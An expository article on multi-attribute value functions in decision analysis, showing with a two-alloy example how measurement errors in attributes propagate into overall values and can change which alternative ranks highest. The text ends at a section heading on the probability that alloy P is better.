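# Multi-attribute value functions and measurement error: how noise in each attribute affects which alternative is chosen

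## Choosing between alternatives from imperfect measurements

A multi-attribute value function combines several properties of an option into one number, so that someone who cares about all of them can rank the options and pick the highest. Methods for building such functions come from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically. The usual calculation treats the properties as known, but people often learn them by measuring or testing, and measurements contain random error. These errors affect the final number, so the highest-ranked option may not be the best one.

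Herrmann and Mehta (2020), in *Lookahead and Hybrid Sample Allocation Procedures for Multiple Attribute Selection Decisions*, describe two decisions that rely on imperfect measurements. In the first, a US government office was evaluating 576 designs for airport radiation detection systems. A design's value depended partly on how well it detected each of eleven types of radiological or nuclear material, and the office had limited resources for finding this out. In the second, an engineer wants an aluminium alloy to replace the grey cast iron in a motor part. Handbooks list each alloy's typical properties, but nobody knows what properties it will have once it is made into this part. The engineer can measure test parts, but the measurements will have some error.

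### Alternatives, attributes and overall value

The alloys in the motor example are the *alternatives*, the options the decision-maker chooses between. An *attribute* is a property of the alternatives that matters to the decision-maker. For the motor part, Herrmann and Mehta list three measures of strength and also elongation, which is how far the metal stretches before it breaks.

The *magnitude* of an attribute is its true level for a given alternative. Herrmann and Mehta use the word for a length, a mass, a score or any other quantity that goes with an attribute, and they assume that every attribute of every alternative has a true magnitude, although the decision-maker does not know it. (Specialists in measurement have grown wary of the term. The 2026 draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* avoids "magnitude", partly because in some contexts it means the same as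 "quantity" and partly because it is hard to translate into some languages. Decision analysts still find it handy.)

Getting from magnitudes to a choice takes two steps. First, a *single-attribute value function* turns the magnitude of one attribute into a score, usually from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. A second function then combines the scores into the alternative's *overall value*. If alternative $i$ has magnitudes $\mu_{i1}, \dots, \mu_{ik}$ on $k$ attributes, its overall value is

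$$v(\mu_{i1}, \dots, \mu_{ik}) = f\big(v_1(\mu_{i1}), \dots, v_k(\mu_{ik})\big),$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the single-attribute value functions and $f$ is the function that combines them. The simplest $f$ is a weighted sum. The *weight* of an attribute is the value of moving it from its worst to its best level in the range considered, as a share of the total, so the weights add up to 1. A weighted sum fits a person's preferences only under certain conditions, and Herrmann and Mehta's formulation leaves $f$ open.

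If the decision-maker knew the magnitudes, there would be little left to do except compute the overall values and take the largest.

### Readings and their errors

What the decision-maker has instead is *readings*. A reading is the measured level of an attribute for one alternative, and the standard model of it is

$$\text{reading} = \text{magnitude} + \text{measurement error},$$

or $w_{ij} = \mu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$ for attribute $j$ of alternative $i$. Suppose an alloy's strength is really 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the error happens to be +0.08. The engineer sees 0.78, and nothing in that number shows how much of it is alloy and how much is error.

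International measurement bodies define error in nearly the same way. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.16 measurement error*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines it as the measured value minus a reference value. A laboratory can work out the error when it calibrates an instrument against a standard whose value it knows almost exactly. When the reference is the unknown true value, as it normally is for a decision-maker, the error is unknown too.

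A measurement error in this sense need not involve a mistake. *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Possolo, 2015), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example in which the voltage at one wall outlet was recorded five times in one day, with readings of 114, 212, 117, 121 and 113 volts. The 212 is probably a slip, since someone could easily have swapped the first two digits of 122. The scatter among the other four comes from real fluctuations in the voltage together with ordinary measurement uncertainty. The additive model is meant for that ordinary kind of error, whereas slips need to be found and discarded.

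Error and uncertainty are also different things. The error in a reading is a single unknown number. Measurement uncertainty, as JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) defines it, is the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. Possolo treats a probability distribution over the possible true values as the complete description of that doubt, and concludes that two specialists can take the same reading from the same device and reasonably state different uncertainties if they knew different things about the object beforehand.

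Measurement uncertainty can matter even when the readings agree. Possolo describes a case in which two measurements of a driver's blood alcohol gave 0.082 and 0.083 grams per 100 millilitres, both above the legal limit of 0.08 that applies on some US federal land. An uncertainty analysis found only a 77% probability that the driver's true level exceeded the limit.

Adding the error to the true value is a modelling choice that does not suit every instrument. Some errors grow in proportion to the quantity measured, so a test might be off by about 5% whether the true value is 10 or 1,000. Possolo notes that if such quantities are positive, the additive model may still hold for the logarithms of the readings.

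### Describing errors with probability

A few concepts from probability are enough to describe errors of this kind.

The *mean* of a random quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If a measurement error has mean zero, the errors above and below the true value average out to about zero over many repetitions.

The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Its unit is awkward (squared volts, for example), so people usually report its square root, the *standard deviation*, which is in the same unit as the readings and gives the typical size of an error.

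*Correlation* measures how far two random quantities tend to move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when two errors tend to be high at the same time and negative when they tend to go in opposite directions. It is zero when the errors are *independent*, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

The *normal distribution*, also called Gaussian, is the symmetric bell-shaped curve. Its mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve. A normally distributed error falls within one standard deviation of its mean about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time.

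Possolo recommends the normal distribution for numerical inputs unless there is a compelling reason to choose another. One such reason is a hard limit on the values the quantity can take, since a normal distribution has no limits. Leber and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource Allocation for Selection Decisions with Measurement Uncertainty*, assumed normal errors in measurements of physical characteristics. Herrmann and Mehta later dropped this assumption and worked with whole numbers, because any real instrument has a finite resolution. A scale that reads to a tenth of a gram, for example, can show only tenths of a gram. Working with whole numbers allows error distributions of any shape but requires much more computation. In their simulations, the magnitudes ranged from 1 to 15 and the errors from −3 to 3.

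Someone also has to supply the standard deviations. Herrmann and Mehta name several sources, including past measurements and calibration data, knowledge of the instrument, the manufacturer's specifications and the uncertainties in published reference data. The scatter in repeated measurements captures only part of the error. Possolo separates *volatile* effects, which change from one reading to the next, from *persistent* effects, which shift all the readings together. His example is a thermometer in a heated bath. Convection currents make successive readings vary, so repeating the measurement reveals their effect. If the thermometer's calibration is off, every reading is off by the same unknown amount, which doesn't show up in the scatter. Persistent effects can also make errors correlated. If one badly calibrated machine tests all the alloys, it may well overrate or underrate all of them.

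### Error, chance and doubtful preferences

Measurement error is one of several reasons a decision-maker may be unsure which alternative is best, and it is easily confused with the others.

Leber and Herrmann (2012), in *Incorporating Attribute Value Uncertainty into Decision Analysis*, named this problem *attribute value uncertainty*. It arises when the true value of an attribute is fixed but the decision-maker has only an uncertain estimate of it, as happens with measurements, experiments or surveys. They criticized decision analysts for paying plenty of attention to other kinds of uncertainty while still entering a single best estimate for each attribute, which can make the best alternative harder to identify.

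Attribute value uncertainty differs from chance in future outcomes. In a risky decision, the result depends on both the alternative chosen and an event that has not happened yet. Leber and Herrmann drew this contrast in *Decision Analysis Methods for Selecting Consumer Services with Attribute Value Uncertainty*, a talk on choosing a roofer from customer reviews. There is attribute value uncertainty because the reviews are fairly unreliable evidence of how satisfied a customer will be. Whether a storm hits the half-finished roof is a matter of chance, and reading more reviews will not help predict it. Similarly, for the motor part, more tests will narrow down an alloy's strength but will not settle how hard the future owner will run the motor.

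Whether variation counts as measurement error or chance depends on how the decision-maker defines the attribute. For example, parts made from the same alloy differ a little in strength. If the attribute is the average strength of all such parts, the difference between the tested part and that average is part of the measurement error. If the attribute is the strength of the one part that will go into a motor, the variation between parts is a chance outcome, and it remains even when the average is known perfectly. Both definitions are valid, but the engineer has to choose one before deciding what counts as error.

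People can also be unsure of their own preferences. An engineer may know both alloys' properties precisely and still not know how much strength is worth giving up for better elongation. More tests on the alloys won't reduce this doubt, because it comes from the engineer's own judgement of the trade-off. *Attribute conflict and preference uncertainty* represents it as random variation in the weights and in the curvature of the single-attribute functions.

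*A hybrid machine learning-enhanced MCDM model for transport safety engineering* (MCDM is multi-criteria decision-making) divides uncertainty more finely, into uncertainty about the data, the decision-maker's judgements, external developments such as policy changes, and the model. For a value function, uncertainty about the model is hard to separate from uncertainty about preferences, because the function is meant to describe those preferences.

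How much each kind of uncertainty matters varies from case to case. *Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients using probabilistic multi criteria decision analysis* combined uncertain clinical data and uncertain patient preferences in one model and applied it to a hypothetical choice among three antidepressants and a placebo. Uncertainty in the clinical evidence seemed to contribute more to doubt about the ranking than uncertainty in the patients' preferences. But the ranking was least certain when the model treated every set of weights as equally likely, which is roughly the position of someone who has not asked the patients anything. So one cannot assume that measurement error always matters more. It is the main subject here because its mathematics is well developed and because, unlike chance, it shrinks with more and better measurements.

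### Two alloys

The example used throughout is an engineer who must choose between two alloys, P and Q, based on their strength and elongation. Higher is better for both attributes, and they have equal weight. The engineer has put each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, and magnitudes, readings and errors are all in units of that scale. The engineer has one reading of each attribute for each alloy, four in all.

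| | Strength | Elongation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading for P | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Reading for Q | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation of the measurement error | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average magnitude among alloys of this kind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of magnitudes among alloys of this kind | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The four errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Their standard deviations depend on the attribute but not on the alloy, since the same strength test is used for both alloys. Strength is measured less precisely than the other attribute. A normal error could push a reading above 1 or below 0, but this is not a problem if 0 and 1 are reference levels that the engineer picked rather than physical limits.

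The last two rows of the table describe how alloys of this kind vary, while the row above them describes measurement error. The analysis that follows depends on this distinction. The 0.10 and 0.05 describe how far readings stray from the true values. The 0.15 describes how much the alloys really differ from each other, which the engineer knows from experience with comparable alloys. Strength and elongation are uncorrelated among those alloys, so a strong alloy is as likely as a weak one to stretch well. This background information is useful, though many decision-makers would not think to use it because it concerns alloys other than the ones being compared.

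The obvious way to choose is to treat the readings as if they were the magnitudes and put them straight into the value function. The result is the *plug-in value*. With a weighted sum, the plug-in values are

$$P: \; 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.65$$

$$Q: \; 0.5 \times 0.62 + 0.5 \times 0.66 = 0.64$$

P scores 0.01 higher. This lead is small compared with the errors in the readings, and it comes entirely from strength, which the engineer measures less well. P's strength reading is also far above what is typical for alloys of this kind, which could mean that P is exceptionally strong or that measurement error raised the reading. Still, if the engineer has to order one of the two alloys today, even a slight lead is some reason to choose P. How far can the engineer trust this ranking?

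## Combining several attributes into one value

If a weighted sum misrepresents what the engineer wants, the engineer can choose the wrong alloy even with perfect measurements, and working out how measurement errors affect the sum is of little use.

### What a value function represents

A value function represents one person's preferences as numbers. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot define it as a function that gives one alternative a number at least as high as another's exactly when the person considers the first at least as good. For this to work, the person must be able to compare any two alternatives, and someone who prefers P to Q and Q to a third alloy must also prefer P to the third.

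The requirement concerns only the order of the alloys. Taking the exponential of every overall value gives a different function with the same ranking, so the size of P's lead over Q, 0.01, has no meaning unless the function satisfies some further condition.

Most applications use the additive form,

$$v(x_1, \dots, x_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, v_j(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the level of attribute $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. In the alloy example each $v_j$ is a straight line, because the score is simply the level on the engineer's scale. An extra 0.1 of strength is then worth the same to a weak alloy as to a strong one.

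The additive form does not require straight lines, and critics sometimes overlook this. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, objects that the wealth a person would want in return for losing some breathable air depends on how much air they have. That is a good argument against adding up raw quantities at a constant rate. It is weaker against additive functions in general, since the function for air can rise steeply where air is scarce and flatten out where it is plentiful. (Curvature also changes what measurement errors do to the overall value, which is a separate problem.)

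### When adding is legitimate

In a sum, the contribution of one attribute does not depend on the others. A sum can therefore represent the person's preferences only if they have a matching property, *mutual preferential independence*. It holds if, whenever two alternatives have the same levels on some attributes, the person's preference between them does not depend on what those levels are.

In an example from the course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a traveler has preferences of this kind if they prefer an afternoon flight to a morning one at any given price, and a $300 ticket to a $500 one at any given hour. By contrast, Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that most gourmets want red wine with beef and white with fish, so they cannot rank the wines until they know the main course.

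With three or more attributes, the condition also covers trade-offs between attributes. Suppose jobs differ in salary, commute and the number of days a week worked at home. Higher pay and a shorter commute are always better, but how much pay someone would give up for a shorter commute surely depends on how often they have to make the trip. Salary and commute as a pair therefore violate the condition, even though each attribute satisfies it on its own, and no sum of single-attribute values can represent these preferences.

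The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for UK officials, describes the practical warning sign as a person hesitating to state a preference because "it depends" on another attribute. The usual fix is to redefine the attributes. Fischer's *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (1972) gives the example of left shoes and right shoes. Their values do not add up, but the number of *pairs* may well add to the value of a wardrobe. In the job example, hours of commuting per week could replace the length of the commute and the number of days at home.

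Researchers disagree somewhat about how often preferences fail the test. Fischer, following the psychologist Ward Edwards, thought that additive functions should suit most decisions without uncertainty. Bouyssou and Pirlot stress that counterexamples are easy to find, but add that many authors blame them on badly chosen attributes. The two positions are compatible if analysts choose the attributes well.

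Mutual preferential independence is also nearly sufficient for an additive value function. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reissued in 2013), the economist Gerard Debreu proved the classic result that independence guarantees such a function when at least three attributes matter to the person and the preferences are orderly and continuous. Continuity means that tiny changes in a level never make an alternative suddenly much better or worse. Any other additive function that gives the same ranking can differ only in its zero points and its unit.

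The alloy example has only two attributes, so this theorem does not cover it. With two attributes independence demands very little: more strength is better at every elongation, more elongation is better at every strength, and that is enough. An additive function needs a further property, the *Thomsen condition*. (Fischer uses a close relative of it under the name *cancellation*.) Writing $\sim$ for indifference, it is

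$$\text{if } (x_1, x_2) \sim (y_1, y_2) \text{ and } (y_1, z_2) \sim (z_1, x_2), \text{ then } (x_1, z_2) \sim (z_1, y_2).$$

For example, suppose the engineer is indifferent between an alloy with strength 0.7 and elongation 0.3 and one with strength 0.4 and elongation 0.6. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 in strength is then worth as much as going from 0.3 to 0.6 in elongation. Suppose the engineer is also indifferent between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3), so going from 0.4 to 0.5 in strength is worth as much as going from 0.3 to 0.4 in elongation. If the attribute values add up, the remaining increases, from 0.5 to 0.7 in strength and from 0.4 to 0.6 in elongation, must also be worth the same. The engineer must then be indifferent between (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6). If the engineer definitely prefers one of these, a sum cannot represent those preferences, whatever the weights and curves. The engineer in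 the running example is indifferent, because equal weights and straight lines give both alloys a value of 0.55.

Both results assume that attribute levels vary continuously. When attributes have only a few discrete grades, a ranking can satisfy independence and the Thomsen condition even though no sum of attribute values reproduces it. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct such a ranking of nine alternatives, using three levels on each of two attributes.

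### Finding the curves and the weights

Knowing that a suitable sum exists does not give the engineer the numbers to put into it. Those come from questions about preferences.

The questions used to build a single-attribute function are usually about *midvalues*. The midvalue of a range is the level that splits it into two improvements of equal worth, so its score is halfway between the scores at the two ends. The Government Analysis Function recommends finding the level that scores 50 out of 100, then the midvalues of the two halves, which score 25 and 75, and drawing a curve through these three points and the two ends of the range. In its example, a fictional crisis response service gains 50 points when its capacity rises from 80 to 100 calls per hour, but only about 10 when it rises from 180 to 200.

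The strict version of the method uses another attribute to judge whether two improvements have equal worth. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, a consultant choosing an office would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. The consultant would accept the same five extra minutes for a rise from 78% to 88%. Both improvements are worth five minutes of commuting, so 78% is the midvalue of the range from 70% to 88%, even though the arithmetic midpoint is 79%.

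The weights come from *swing weighting*. The analyst asks the person to imagine an alternative with the worst level on every attribute and pick the attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. The person ranks the other swings and rates each against the first, and the analyst divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings. For example, ratings of 100, 60 and 40 become weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The engineer with the two alloys gave both swings the same rating.

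The analyst never asks which attribute is more important. Bouyssou and Pirlot think that question makes no sense for an additive function, and the Government Analysis Function rejects weights based on it. For instance, if the safest and least safe options hardly differ in safety, the swing is small and safety should get a small weight, even though it sounds important enough to deserve a very high one. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts still judge weights by importance alone.

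Rescaling an attribute without adjusting the weights can reverse the ranking of the two alloys. Suppose the engineer learns that no suitable alloy has an elongation below 0.25 or above 0.75, and rescales elongation so that these levels score 0 and 1. P's elongation reading of 0.40 now scores 0.30, and Q's reading of 0.66 scores 0.82. If the weights stay at 0.5 each, Q beats P by 0.72 to 0.60, even though neither the alloys nor the engineer's preferences have changed. The swing in elongation is now half as long, so it is worth half as much as the swing in strength, and the correct weights are 2/3 for strength and 1/3 for elongation. With these weights, P scores 0.70 and Q about 0.69, which restores the original order.

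A weight therefore has no meaning without the range it belongs to. How well people adjust their weights to the range depends on the method used to elicit them. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, weights from swing and trade-off questions responded more to the range than weights from direct ratio judgements did. This is some reason to prefer swing questions, apart from the errors people make in judging any weight.

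### Order and strength of preference

Many people answer midvalue questions without thinking about a second attribute. Smith and Dyer argued about whether this matters, and the argument led to their paper *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021). In it, they recall discussing a US Air Force study that had scored 43 system concepts on 134 attributes. Project teams agreed on the shape of each single-attribute function (linear, concave, convex or S-shaped), and the study's analysts combined the functions in a weighted sum. Smith thought preferential independence was enough to justify this. Dyer replied that the method also required an assumption about the size of improvements.

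An *ordinal* value function represents only which alternatives a person prefers. A *measurable* value function also represents *strength of preference*, so a larger difference in value means that the person sees a larger improvement. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a young doctor who rates five cities as places to work. San Francisco gets 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If the function is ordinal, these ratings give only the order of the cities, but if it is measurable, they also imply that the doctor considers moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points).

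Squaring the ratings would keep their order but distort comparisons between improvements. Only the zero point and unit of a measurable function can be changed, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of ratings remain meaningless, so it would be wrong to conclude that Los Angeles is 2.7 times as good as Chicago.

Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, worked out when such a function is additive. The preferences must satisfy two conditions besides preferential independence. The first, *difference consistency*, is little more than logic. If the doctor prefers Boston to Chicago, then going from Ann Arbor to Boston must be a bigger improvement than going from Ann Arbor to Chicago. The second, *difference independence*, is more demanding. For at least one attribute, a given change must be an equally large improvement whatever the levels of the other attributes.

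For the alloys, preferential independence requires only that a stronger alloy be better at any given elongation. Difference independence requires that raising strength from 0.4 to 0.6 improve a brittle alloy as much as one that stretches well. An engineer could reasonably doubt that, since extra strength may be worth less in a part that is likely to snap.

Where difference independence fails, a weaker condition may still hold. Under *weak difference independence*, the sizes of the improvements in one attribute may vary with the other attributes, but their ranking from largest to smallest may not. Together with mutual preferential independence, this leads to a function that is either additive or *multiplicative*. (A short note, *On the difference between the cardinalities of measurable value functions* (1997), later showed that the proof needs one more technical condition.) The multiplicative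 form is

$$1 + k\,v = \prod_{j} \big(1 + k\,k_j\,v_j(x_j)\big).$$

The constant $k_j$ is the overall value of an alternative with the best level on attribute $j$ and the worst on all the others, and $k$ is chosen so that the best alternative on every attribute gets 1. With two attributes this becomes

$$v = k_1 v_1 + k_2 v_2 + k\,k_1 k_2\, v_1 v_2.$$

The last term, a product, distinguishes this form from a sum. If it is positive, each attribute is worth more when the other is high. Suppose the engineer assigns a value of 0.3 to an alloy with the best strength and the worst elongation, and also 0.3 to one with the worst strength and the best elongation. The product term then needs a coefficient of 0.4 so that an alloy with the best of both gets a value of 1. On the same four readings, P now gets 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.534, and Q gets 0.186 + 0.198 + 0.4 × 0.409 = 0.548. Q now scores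 higher because it is the more balanced alloy. Even without measurement error, the choice here depends on whether the engineer thinks the two properties reinforce each other.

### A midpoint of 0.60 or 0.447

Smith and Dyer built an example to show what happens when an analyst skips this check. A person values a life by its quality $q$, its length $l$ in years and its annual consumption $c$, according to the measurable function

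$$v(q, l, c) = q \times l^{0.5} \times u(c),$$

where $u$ is positive and increasing. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, with 1 as perfect health and 0 as a state no better than death, and length runs up to 50 years.

When length of life is positive, these preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, but they violate difference independence because better health is worth more to someone who will enjoy it for longer. Leaving consumption aside, raising $q$ from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.4 × √4 = 0.8 to the value of a life of 4 years and 0.4 × √49 = 2.8 to the value of a life of 49 years.

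Since preferential independence holds, a correct additive form exists. Taking logarithms gives it:

$$\ln q + 0.5 \ln l + \ln u(c).$$

This ranks lives exactly as the original function does. (The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the range of $l$ has to start a little above zero.)

The analyst, who doesn't know any of this, asks for the midvalue of $q$ between 0.2 and 1. The person thinks only about health, where value rises in proportion to $q$, and so naturally answers 0.60. This answer accurately describes the person's strength of preference, but it causes problems when the analyst puts it into a sum.

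The strict question asks for the level $q_m$ at which the person would give up the same number of years, $d$, to go from 0.2 to $q_m$ as to go from $q_m$ to 1. Starting from 50 years, with consumption constant, this means

$$0.2\sqrt{50} = q_m\sqrt{50 - d} \quad \text{and} \quad q_m\sqrt{50} = 1 \times \sqrt{50 - d}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives $0.2/q_m = q_m$, so $q_m = \sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$, and $d$ is 40 years. Starting from 45 years instead changes $d$ to 36 but does not change the midvalue. On the logarithmic scale, 0.447 is halfway between 0.2 and 1, as expected.

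If the person answers the questions about length and consumption in the same careless way, the analyst adds multiples of $q$, $\sqrt{l}$ and $u(c)$, although the person really multiplies them. Smith and Dyer note that such a sum can misrank alternatives. In the example below, three treatments lead to the same consumption, and the careless sum scores quality as $(q - 0.2)/0.8$ and length as $\sqrt{l/50}$, with equal weights.

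| Treatment | Quality $q$ | Years $l$ | True value, $q\sqrt{l}$ | Careless sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.641 |
| B | 0.6 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.533 |
| C | 0.2 | 49 | 1.4 | 0.495 |

The person prefers B to A, but the carelessly computed sum puts A well ahead. No choice of weights fixes this, because A scores higher than B whenever quality has more than about 0.36 of the weight, and C scores higher than B whenever quality has less than about 0.46. B is the best treatment, but it never ranks first.

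Dyer thinks almost no analysts ask the strict question, because it requires a person to balance two indifferences at once. The paper mentions only one known application of the strict method, and even there it is unclear whether the participants thought about the second attribute. Smith and Dyer advise checking two things before using a sum: whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the other attributes, and whether the size of an improvement in one attribute depends on the others. In the example, the second check would have been enough to stop the analyst from using a sum.

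### The objection that no choice reveals strength of preference

Some economists and decision theorists do not accept that strength of preference means anything. The doctor reveals a preference by taking the job in San Francisco over the one in Boston, but no choice, real or hypothetical, corresponds to the judgement that one move is a bigger improvement than another. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that, if asked to compare improvements in this way, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." And if the analysis is meant to help someone choose, it is not obvious why anything beyond the order of preference should matter.

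Smith, who was the sceptic of the pair, proposed to replace strength of preference with willingness to pay. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between a job in Los Angeles at $100,000 and an equally prestigious job in Ann Arbor at $120,000, with both salaries adjusted for the cost of living. Then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year more than Ann Arbor. The analyst can price each city and each level of prestige in this way and add the prices to the salary:

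$$v(s, l, p) = s + \Delta_l(l) + \Delta_p(p),$$

where $s$ is salary, $l$ is now location, $p$ is prestige and each $\Delta$ is a sum of money. Every number in this function comes from a choice between jobs, and it makes sense to ask whether one city's price exceeds another's by a lot or a little.

Dyer answered that this is a measurable additive value function under another name. To add the prices, Smith had to assume preferential independence and also that the price of a city does not depend on the salary, which amounts to difference independence. Using prices gives strength of preference a meaning that Machina could accept, but it still requires these assumptions and adds another, that value rises linearly with money. A doctor who would pay more to live in San Francisco on a higher salary does not fit these assumptions. Public agencies often face a further difficulty, because the experts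 who judge the benefits have little to do with the budget.

If the additive form is correct, a lead in value can also be expressed as an amount of an attribute other than money. P's lead of 0.01 over Q is worth exactly 0.02 of strength, since an alloy with P's elongation and a strength of 0.88 would tie with Q. The engineer can therefore understand the lead as a trade-off, without judging how intensely they prefer P. This doesn't justify the shortcut of asking about one attribute at a time, which still requires difference independence.

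### Value and utility

A value function ranks outcomes that the person is sure to get. When outcomes are uncertain, the person ranks the prospects by the expected value of a *utility function*. Abbas explains utility as a probability. The utility of an outcome is the lowest chance of getting the best possible outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the person would accept in exchange for it. If that chance is 0.8, the outcome has a utility of 0.8.

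One way to build a utility function for several attributes is to start from a value function and add attitude to risk:

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_k) = g\big(v(x_1, \dots, x_k)\big),$$

where $g$ is increasing. Suppose an engineer can have an alloy with an overall value of 0.65 for certain or take an even chance of 0.4 or 0.9, which also averages 0.65. If $g$ is the square root, the sure alloy has a utility of 0.806 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.791. This engineer takes the sure alloy, and someone who looked only at average value would see no difference between them.

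Value functions come from people's answers to questions about improvements, and utility functions come from their answers to questions about gambles. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* reports that these answers differ in practice as well as in theory, so an analyst can't assume that one function will serve for both.

Utility functions can also be additive, but this requires a stronger condition called *additive independence*. Preferences between gambles must depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute taken separately, not on which levels occur together. Fischer illustrates this with two coin-toss gambles. The first gives either $5,000 and a new Volvo or $10 and a rusty hubcap. The second gives either $5,000 and the hubcap or $10 and the Volvo. Each prize has a 50% chance in both gambles, so anyone with an additive utility function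 must be indifferent between them. In Fischer's casual survey, most people preferred the second gamble, which guarantees something good.

Their preferences may still satisfy *utility independence*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made central to the subject in the 1970s. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the person's preferences between gambles on that attribute stay the same whatever fixed levels the others have. If this is true of each attribute singly, the utility function is *multilinear*: a sum of the single-attribute utilities and all their products, each with its own constant. If it is true of every group of attributes, the function simplifies to

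$$1 + k\,u = \prod_{j} \big(1 + k\,k_j\,u_j(x_j)\big),$$

or, when $k$ is zero, to the additive form $u = \sum_j k_j u_j(x_j)$. This has the same shape as the multiplicative value function, but the $u_j$ come from gambles and contain attitudes to risk. The people who preferred Fischer's second gamble would have a negative $k$, which makes the car worth less to someone who already has the $5,000.

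Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, showed how to avoid checking every group of attributes. His method needs only as many assumptions as there are attributes, each about trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one. He applied it to a planning problem in Mexico City with six attributes. The assumptions can still be hard to believe. Abbas points out that if health and wealth are utility independent of each other, falling ill cannot change a person's attitude to financial gambles.

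An additive value function does not imply additive utility. If the engineer's overall value is a weighted sum and $g(v) = 1 - e^{-\gamma v}$, a common way to represent a constant aversion to risk, then

$$1 - u = \prod_j e^{-\gamma w_j v_j(x_j)},$$

which is multiplicative. Measurement error makes this relevant to the two alloys even though neither involves a gamble in the ordinary sense, because the engineer doesn't know what overall value either alloy really has. An engineer who is neutral towards risk in overall value can use $v$ itself as the utility function and compare the alloys by their average values, given the readings. A more cautious engineer has to average $u$, and may then choose differently.

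## How measurement errors add up in a weighted sum

The engineer can't judge whether P's lead of 0.01 is meaningful without knowing how large a lead the measurement errors alone could produce. We can calculate this with a few lines of algebra when the value function is a weighted sum and each score is a linear function of its attribute.

### The error in one overall value

Write $v_i$ for the true overall value of alternative $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its plug-in value. Every reading is a magnitude plus an error, so

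$$\hat v_i = \sum_j w_j(\mu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}) = v_i + \sum_j w_j\,\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The error in the overall value is the weighted sum of the errors in the readings. If those have mean zero, so does the sum. If they are also independent, its variance is

$$s_v^2 = \sum_j w_j^2 s_j^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the error on attribute $j$. The weights appear squared because variance is an average of squares: halving an error divides its variance by four. The variances add because the square of a sum, $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$, has a cross term that averages to zero when the two errors are independent.

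For either alloy this gives

$$0.5^2 \times 0.10^2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0025 + 0.000625 = 0.003125,$$

and the square root is 0.056. That is smaller than 0.075, the plain average of the two standard deviations, because the two errors sometimes point in opposite directions and partly offset each other.

The error in strength contributes 80% of the variance, even though the weights are equal and the error is only twice as large as the error in elongation. Measuring elongation perfectly would reduce the standard deviation from 0.056 to 0.050, whereas halving the error in strength would reduce it to 0.035.

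The weights and the errors have to refer to the same scale. On the rescaled elongation scale, with its weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the error in elongation doubles to 0.10 because the new unit is half as long. Strength still contributes 80% of the variance, and P's lead and the error in that lead grow by the same factor.

If the errors on different attributes are correlated, the cross terms no longer vanish:

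$$s_v^2 = \sum_j w_j^2 s_j^2 + 2\sum_{j<\ell} w_j w_\ell\,\mathrm{cov}_{j\ell}.$$

The *covariance* $\mathrm{cov}_{j\ell}$ is the average product of the two errors, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations. Suppose the engineer measures strength and elongation on the same test part, and parts vary in how many gas pores they contain. A porous part is weaker and stretches less before breaking, so the two errors tend to have the same sign. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the overall value rises from 0.056 to 0.066. If the parts vary mainly in a heat treatment that makes them stronger but less stretchy, the correlation is negative, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers the standard deviation from 0.056 to 0.043.

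JCGM (2008), the guide that most measurement laboratories follow, gives both formulas in a more general form called the *law of propagation of uncertainty*. This form replaces each weight with a sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the result changes per unit change in the corresponding input. The law is exact for a weighted sum but only approximate for a curved function.

Decision analysts have used this kind of calculation for decades. *The propagation of errors in multiple attribute decision analysis* (1989) calculated how errors in ratings and weights affect each alternative's value, to better distinguish close competitors. It dealt mainly with imprecise, subjective ratings, especially of attributes without a price. Leber's dissertation, *Optimal Budget-Constrained Sample Allocation for Selection Decisions with Multiple Uncertain Attributes* (2016), is closer to the alloy problem.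 It assumes an additive value function and uses the uncertainty in the measured attributes to calculate a probability distribution for each alternative's overall value. If the readings are the only information about the two alloys, these distributions are nearly identical bell curves centred on 0.65 and 0.64, each with a standard deviation of 0.056.

### How likely P is to be better

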